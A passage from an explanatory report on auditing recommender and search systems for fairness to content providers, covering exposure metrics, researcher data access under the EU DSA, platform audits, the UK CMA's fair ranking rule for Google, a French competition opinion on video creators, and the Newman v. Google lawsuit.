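| Video games | 210,000 | 3,170 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Alaskan businesses | 185,000 | 24,200 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Beers | 1,920 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.024 |

Methods that equalise exposure do badly here because they are designed for a different goal. When Tu and colleagues gave these methods the new goal, the scores fell below 0.3 on every dataset. The simple rule came close to EquityRank on three datasets and beat it on the fourth, although EquityRank kept more relevance when the fairness requirement was strict. The results in the table therefore depend much more on the goal than on the choice of algorithm.

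Tu and colleagues also report that providers who valued sales more got a larger share of their gain from sales. The correlation was between 0.51 and 0.85 for EquityRank, but at most 0.32 for the simple rule. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the higher correlation may simply mean that EquityRank matched items to users better. In Tu and colleagues' formula, the ratio of a provider's gain from sales to its gain from views is v_b ÷ v_e multiplied by the average relevance of the recommendations. If every recommendation reached somebody certain to buy, the correlation would be perfect even for a system with no information about what providers wanted.

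Tu and colleagues had no data from real sellers, so they also invented the providers' wishes, drawing the values and targets at random. The targets came from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, which falls below zero 2.3 per cent of the time. Unless the program discarded negative draws, about two of the 105 makers of musical instruments would have had a loss as their target.

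A bigger difficulty is where real targets would come from. Tu and colleagues suggest that platforms and providers negotiate them, and mention that merchants who pay higher promotional fees could expect greater returns. By that standard, a platform that sold its best positions to the richest brands might count as fair. Providers would also have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

One advantage of measuring exposure is that the platform controls it. A seller's income also depends on prices, product quality and public taste, so the recommender may not be the cause of an income gap. If some listeners avoid songs by women, for example, equal income would require the system to show women's songs more often than equally relevant songs by men. That policy can be defended, but it goes beyond giving relevant items the same chance of being seen. Exposure also helps measure the benefit to users. *Exposure-Based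 Reinforcement Learning to Rank* defines a list's usefulness as the sum of each item's exposure multiplied by its relevance, so a system can weigh users' and providers' interests in the same terms.

The best objection to plain exposure is that platforms also control when and to whom they show an item. If one group's songs appear mostly at three in the morning, or mostly to people who never play anything to the end, equal exposure totals hide a disadvantage that the platform created. An auditor can account for this by weighting each view by the time and the kind of user. Using the same weights for every provider would keep differences in price or quality out of the measure. The weights would have to come from data on plays or purchases, which outsiders rarely have.

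## Who can run the check, and what does the law require?

To test whether a recommender gives providers equal opportunity, an auditor needs the lists that users saw, a record of which items were relevant to them, each provider's group, and random traffic to reveal relevant items that the system did not show. A platform can collect all of this, but everyone else has less data. None of the UK and EU rules described below requires a platform to combine these data and report the result.

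### What each party can observe

| Who | Lists | Relevance | Provider groups | Random traffic | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Their own | Their own reactions | Public or guessed | No | What the system showed one person |
| A provider with a dashboard | None, only totals for their own items | Reactions to their own items | Their own | No | Whether their own exposure rose or fell |
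| Researchers with test accounts | Everything those accounts see | None, as the accounts have no tastes | Public or guessed | No | How a setting or a user's profile changes the lists |
| Researchers with donated data | Volunteers' lists | Volunteers' reactions and survey answers | Public or guessed | Only through a survey | Exposure by group and, with a survey, a rough test of equal opportunity among volunteers |
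| Researchers with a research interface | None, only posts and view totals | Public likes and shares | Public or guessed | No | Views by group, for the posts included |
| A regulator | Those it obtains from the platform | The platform's records | The platform's records | If the platform runs it | Equal opportunity, if it asks for the right data |
| The platform | All | All recorded reactions | Sometimes known | If it runs it | Equal opportunity, with a margin of error |

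A musician's dashboard may show that a song's monthly views fell from 10,000 to 6,000. The recommender may have demoted the song, or listeners may have lost interest or found newer songs they prefer. The musician can't tell which from the dashboard, because it has no figures for other musicians or for listeners who would have liked the song but never saw it. If 500 female and 500 male musicians pooled their dashboards, they could compare the two groups' average exposure, but that would test only demographic parity.

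Test accounts, also called sock puppets, are profiles that software operates as if they belonged to real people. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, want platform audits to use them more. As an example, they describe a test of whether a platform complies with the EU's ban on showing minors adverts based on profiling. Some accounts give an age of 14 to 17 and others an age of 18 to 25, with the same interests in both groups. Each account uses the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the researchers count the adverts that match its interests. If the minors' accounts don't get significantly fewer such adverts than the adults' accounts, the researchers conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

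With only a few accounts, that rule could fail a platform that obeyed the ban, because hardly any difference would be statistically significant. With thousands of accounts, it would pass a platform that profiled minors half as much as adults, although the law forbids profiling minors for adverts at all. A better test would be whether minors who have watched gaming videos get more gaming adverts than minors who haven't.

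The main weakness of test accounts for checking fairness to providers is that they are run by programs, which have no musical preferences. Researchers could avoid this problem by acting as providers and uploading the same song under two artists' names, one typical of each group, then counting how many listeners each version reaches. Relevance would be equal by design, as in the experiment by Monaco and colleagues with real and invented brand names. They would need many pairs, because a few early clicks can decide how far a song spreads, and the platform might detect the duplicates. The test would also measure only the effect of the name, so it wouldn't detect a recommender that didn't use names but was bad at finding listeners for the kind of music that one group mostly makes.

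Volunteers who donate their viewing data have tastes of their own, and researchers can ask them about videos they have never seen. Suppose 1,000 volunteers each rate 15 videos drawn at random from the catalogue, and 1 per cent of the ratings mark a video from a particular group as relevant. Those 150 ratings would give the group's share a relative standard error of about 8 per cent. Comparing two such groups would raise the error to about 11 per cent, even if the volunteers' recommendation lists added none. That is precise enough to detect a large gap but not a gap of 10 per cent. The volunteers may also not be typical users, and only the platform has the full catalogue to draw the videos from.

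### What EU law lets researchers see

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for very large online platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Article 40(12) requires these platforms to give researchers access to publicly accessible data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. Most do this through a research interface that researchers' programs can query for posts.

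Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, measured how much these interfaces leave out. They ran a test account on TikTok from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election, and another on Instagram in January and February 2025, before the German election. Both accounts mainly watched political content. The researchers recorded everything the platforms sent to the accounts' browsers, then requested the same posts through the research interfaces. The interfaces returned about 75 per cent of the posts TikTok had recommended and about 50 per cent of those from Instagram.

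Meta, which owns Instagram, leaves out accounts with too few followers. It lowered the minimum from 25,000 to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. Of the posts shown to the Instagram test account, 49 per cent came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, 11 per cent from accounts with fewer than 1,000, and 2.5 per cent from accounts with fewer than 100. Researchers could not have compared small creators with large ones under the 25,000 minimum. The minimum of 100 makes that comparison possible. It also means that the figure of 50 per cent probably exaggerates how much of Instagram is still missing.

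TikTok's interface leaves out creators under 18, so nobody can use it to check whether TikTok treats them fairly. They made only 0.6 per cent of the posts in the sample. Both interfaces also lack live broadcasts and Instagram's short-lived Stories.

Researchers also lose data when posts are deleted. When Bekavac and Mayer looked for the TikTok posts again in early March 2025, 23 per cent had been deleted or become unavailable. Both platforms require researchers to remove such posts from their datasets. If a platform deletes one group's posts more often, the remaining data will understate how much exposure that group had.

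The interfaces also supply less information about each post. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields and the research interface returned 100. The names of some missing fields suggest limits on sharing or distribution, which would help explain a provider's low exposure. Bekavac and Mayer had to infer what these fields mean from their names, because Meta doesn't document them.

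Their criticism of request limits matters less for a fairness audit. TikTok allows 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day, while Meta allows 1,000 queries and 500,000 records a week. Either allowance is far more than the few hundred or few thousand slots needed to detect a moderate gap in exposure. A higher limit would only provide more posts with total view counts, which don't show who saw a post, in what position, or who would have wanted it.

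The study used only one account per platform, and both accounts had political interests, so the exact percentages may not hold for music or shopping. But the rules that exclude small accounts or young creators apply regardless of subject.

The European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for giving researchers too little access to data. On the same issue, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached Article 40(12).

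Another provision, Article 40(4), lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request data that platforms don't publish. In principle this could include recommendation logs and the results of random traffic. The request must concern systemic risks, but these include harm to fundamental rights, so a study of discrimination against creators might qualify.

### What auditors have tested

Very large platforms must also pay an independent firm to audit their compliance with the DSA every year. For recommenders, the auditors check compliance with two articles. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors that determine recommendations, and to let users change their settings where the platform offers a choice. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Neither article requires platforms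 to treat providers equally.

*From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the first round of these audits, and Solarova and colleagues examined the public reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in more detail. The audit firms had tested the same duties in very different ways.

| Platform | How the auditor checked users' control over recommendations |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings |
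| Facebook and Instagram | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach |
| Pinterest | Examined documentation and code |
| TikTok | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| X | Could not carry out the planned tests for lack of resources |

The YouTube method comes closest to measuring an outcome, but its auditors did not report how much the recommendations changed. TikTok's auditors admitted they could not tell whether the settings had worked throughout the year, and they gave TikTok a negative conclusion. The other platforms in the study by Solarova and colleagues got positive conclusions even though their systems were just as hard to test. An auditor who admits what they could not verify can therefore make a platform look worse than a less demanding auditor would.

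The results also depended heavily on definitions. The DSA forbids profiling-based adverts when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Facebook's auditors took this to mean the user's stated age, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 counted as an adult. According to Chapman, the auditors noted that many of the obligations depended on the platform's own definitions. The same could happen in an audit of fairness to providers, where a platform that counted only clicked items as relevant would pass every time.

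Auditors also need to check platforms' explanations for their recommendations against actual behaviour, because the explanations can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study of accounts that had never commented on TikTok. For 34 per cent of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok's stated reason was that the account had commented on similar videos.

The study covers only the public versions of four reports on the period from August 2023 to June 2024. The confidential versions may describe better tests, and later auditors may have improved their methods. But even a perfect test of users' settings would not show whether relevant items from two groups of providers have the same chance of exposure.

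### The UK's fair ranking rule for Google

In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on how Google runs that service. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision of 17 June, explains one of these rules, which covers how Google treats providers. Website owners had complained that Google might promote or demote their pages for unfair reasons, and that it gave them too little warning of changes and no effective way to object.

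The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the binding rule. The rule protects "publishers", meaning anyone who makes content available on the web, and applies to unpaid results shown to people in the UK. It also applies to results within Google's AI features, such as AI Overviews (summaries above the ordinary results) and AI Mode (a conversational form of search). It covers Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles, so it isn't limited to results for typed queries.

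Google must rank with "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". The CMA spells this out as a ban on taking into account whether a publisher

- advertises on Google,
- has other commercial arrangements or contracts with Google,
- has opted out of letting Google use its content in AI features or in services outside search, or
- has exercised legal rights against Google.

Google must also apply the same criteria to its own services as to equivalent services from other companies. When it introduces a new search feature, it may depart from this duty for up to six months, but only as far as necessary to find out how useful the feature is.

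The rule also requires Google to explain how it ranks pages and to announce important changes. Google must give publishers at least 30 business days' notice of a change if they can do something to protect their position, and at least 15 for other significant changes that it can explain. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* say that the general explanation must be detailed enough for publishers "to identify possible instances of discrimination or distortion". But when Google announces a change, it doesn't have to reveal the signals behind its scores or anything that would help people manipulate the results. A publisher may therefore learn that Google rewards high-quality pages without learning how it measures quality.

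If at least 50 publishers complain about a change's effects on a market within 30 business days of the change taking full effect, Google has to send the details to the CMA. Google proposed the figure of 50. Separate websites count as separate publishers even if one company owns them all, so a chain of 50 local newspapers could reach the threshold alone. A group of 40 independent Welsh-language news sites could not, though the CMA can still take up their case on its own initiative. Complaints solely about one publisher's position relative to another's fall outside this process. That is reasonable for a process about whole markets, but the publisher with the most direct grievance has to look for help elsewhere.

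Publishers have separate rights when Google's staff penalise a site. They can ask Google to reconsider, and the CMA expects a reply within 14 business days. If staff have removed the site from Google's index, the owner can also use an outside process for settling disputes.

### What Google has to prove

Google must comply by 17 December 2026, according to the CMA's short guide, *Fair ranking conduct requirement*, and the first compliance report is due a month later. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR compliance reporting notice* (2026) requires Google to describe its internal policies and how it monitors and enforces them, explain the changes it has made, and summarise the complaints it has received. The report must also include figures such as the number of publishers who complained about each important change and the percentage of requests for reconsideration that took more than 14 business days.

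The list does not include a measure of outcomes, so Google doesn't have to report how much exposure different groups of publishers received or how often their relevant pages appeared. But the notice does require "relevant supporting data" and enough explanation for the CMA to verify compliance, and Google could choose to provide such figures as part of that. The CMA can also demand information or commission a report from outside experts.

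The CMA originally proposed that an independent firm first audit Google's ranking processes. Several publishers and trade groups supported the idea, but Google called it unnecessary and inefficient and offered to conduct its own audit. The CMA settled for a written plan of how Google would comply. It also declined to define "objective", although some respondents had asked for criteria that outsiders could verify.

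The CMA will separately assess whether the rule works, mainly by asking Google and the affected businesses. It says no response to its consultation proposed specific metrics for this. Yet the campaign group Movement for an Open Web asked in a submission for "output measures of the placement of results". The group suggested checking over three days whether a remedy had restored a lost 30 per cent. Three days might be enough to measure a large change in traffic on a busy search engine. But traffic can recover for reasons unrelated to ranking, and the test would not show whether relevant pages had an equal chance of appearing.

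### Fair criteria and unequal results

A search engine can use the same criteria for everyone and still fail to give providers equal opportunity. Suppose it ranks pages by how well they match the query and how many other sites link to them, and ignores advertising, contracts and lawsuits. Large publishers have more links, so 500 of their 1,000 relevant pages (50 per cent) reach the top ten, compared with 200 of the 1,000 relevant pages (20 per cent) from small publishers.

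A search engine can also use a forbidden criterion and still produce equal rates. For example, 40 per cent of relevant pages from publishers who don't advertise might normally reach the top ten, compared with 30 per cent for advertisers. If the search engine secretly demotes the non-advertisers until both rates are 35 per cent, the groups have equal opportunity, but the search engine is breaking the rule by using advertising status to rank pages.

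The CMA therefore has good reason to examine Google's criteria directly. Outcome data would still be useful as a warning, because if relevant pages from non-advertisers were much less likely to appear, the CMA would know where to look. Google also knows which publishers advertise, have contracts with it or have opted out of its AI features, so auditors would not have to guess which publishers belong to these groups.

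Opting out offers a particularly good test because the CMA could compare the same publishers' exposure before and after. If 200 publishers opted out and their relevant pages then lost a tenth of their exposure in ordinary results, while those of 200 similar publishers who stayed in lost none, that would be strong evidence that Google had penalised publishers for opting out. The comparison would have to exclude AI answers, where publishers who opt out would lose exposure anyway.

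The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) also regulates ranking, but only by companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids them to rank their own services more favourably than similar services from others, and requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), Google Search breaks this rule by favouring services of its parent company, Alphabet, including those for comparing prices and finding flights, trains and hotels.

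*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google was fined 460 million euros for a breach that began in March 2024. The finding does not cover AI Overviews. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a separate penalty for restrictions on app developers brought the total to 890 million euros.

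The decision compares Alphabet's services with their competitors. A search engine could treat both alike and still show relevant pages from small publishers less often than those from large ones.

### What French video creators told the competition authority

*Opinion 26-A-02 of 18 February 2026* (2026), by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, deals directly with recommendation. The authority investigated the online video market, where more than 150,000 people in France work as professional creators. It questioned platforms, agencies and creators, and surveyed 201 of the most popular creators on five platforms. More than 90 per cent said that the way platforms rank their videos affects competition between creators.

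Platforms already publish the main factors in their recommendations, as the DSA requires. The authority still found the systems "particularly opaque" for creators, who mostly have to guess from experience how they work. One creator thought platforms favoured videos that hold viewers' attention in the first few seconds, while another thought frequent posting mattered most. A trade association complained that platforms change their algorithms without notice, which can hurt one creator and help another who covers a similar subject.

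The survey is good evidence that successful creators find the systems hard to understand. It is weaker evidence about small creators because it largely left them out. It also did not measure whether relevant videos have an equal chance of exposure. The authority says recommendations help well-known creators reach a wider audience, and their higher income pays for more ambitious videos. But many viewers may prefer those videos, so greater exposure for famous creators doesn't by itself violate equal opportunity.

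The authority describes several ways a platform might profit from unfair recommendations. It could favour videos that attract more advertising or that creators made with its own editing tools. It could also demote videos sponsored directly by a brand, to push brands into buying adverts from the platform instead. The authority notes that this would be difficult to detect.

The last example would be easier to test than most, because French law requires creators to label sponsored videos. Outsiders can therefore see which videos are labelled as sponsored, and the platform can compare how often it recommends relevant videos with and without the label. It would have to compare videos by the same creators, since those who attract sponsors are probably better known.

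The Autorité de la concurrence recommends that platforms explain their systems and any changes more clearly, and that they provide staff who can tell a creator why a video has lost visibility. It also warns that unfair recommendations could break competition law. But its opinion is advisory and does not decide whether any platform has acted illegally.

### Newman v. Google

A US lawsuit shows how hard it is for creators to prove unequal treatment from outside. In 2020, Kimberly Carleste Newman and other creators sued Google, which owns YouTube. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint*, the creators, who are African American and Hispanic, alleged that YouTube restricted their videos but not similar videos by white users. They argued that this broke YouTube's promise to apply its content rules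 to everyone equally. The case was therefore mainly about moderation rather than the order of recommendations.

An earlier version of the complaint included a chart comparing 33 of the plaintiffs' restricted videos with unrestricted videos by white creators. Law Street Media reported that the court found the plaintiffs' claim under federal civil rights law failed even with the chart. In July 2022, the court permanently dismissed all the federal claims but let the plaintiffs revise other claims, including the claim that YouTube had broken a contract.

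The final complaint relied on another comparison of a few dozen videos. Goldman's *Court Doesn't Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly* reports that the court considered this sample too small to be reliable. The judge, Vince Chhabria, accepted that YouTube's algorithm could plausibly discriminate by race. But he ruled that these allegations did not come close to suggesting that it had discriminated against the plaintiffs, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Prevails In Battle With Content Creators Who Alleged Discrimination*.

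A larger chart of the same kind would not have solved the problem. Suppose YouTube restricts 10 per cent of videos about racism, whoever makes them. If Black creators post 500 such videos and white creators post 5,000, YouTube restricts 50 and 500 of them. The plaintiffs could still fill a chart with 33 of their own restricted videos and 33 of the 4,500 unrestricted videos by white creators. To show discrimination, they would need the share of comparable videos that YouTube restricted in each group, which means also counting the plaintiffs' videos that it did not restrict.

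A case about recommendations would be even harder. Creators can often find out that a platform has restricted a video, but they can't see the lists it didn't appear in or identify the users who would have wanted it.

Even with reliable rates for the whole site, the plaintiffs might have lost. Goldman notes that the court rejected the small sample but also said that general statistics about discrimination across YouTube would not matter. This is probably because the plaintiffs had to show that YouTube had broken its promise to them personally. If a filter restricted 20 per cent of Black creators' videos and 10 per cent of comparable videos by white creators, about half of the restrictions on Black creators would be due to unequal treatment. The rates would not show which half, so no creator could use them to prove that a particular video should have stayed unrestricted. Goldman wonders whether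 a large group of plaintiffs with many more videos might succeed, or whether the court would accept only direct evidence of individual discriminatory decisions.
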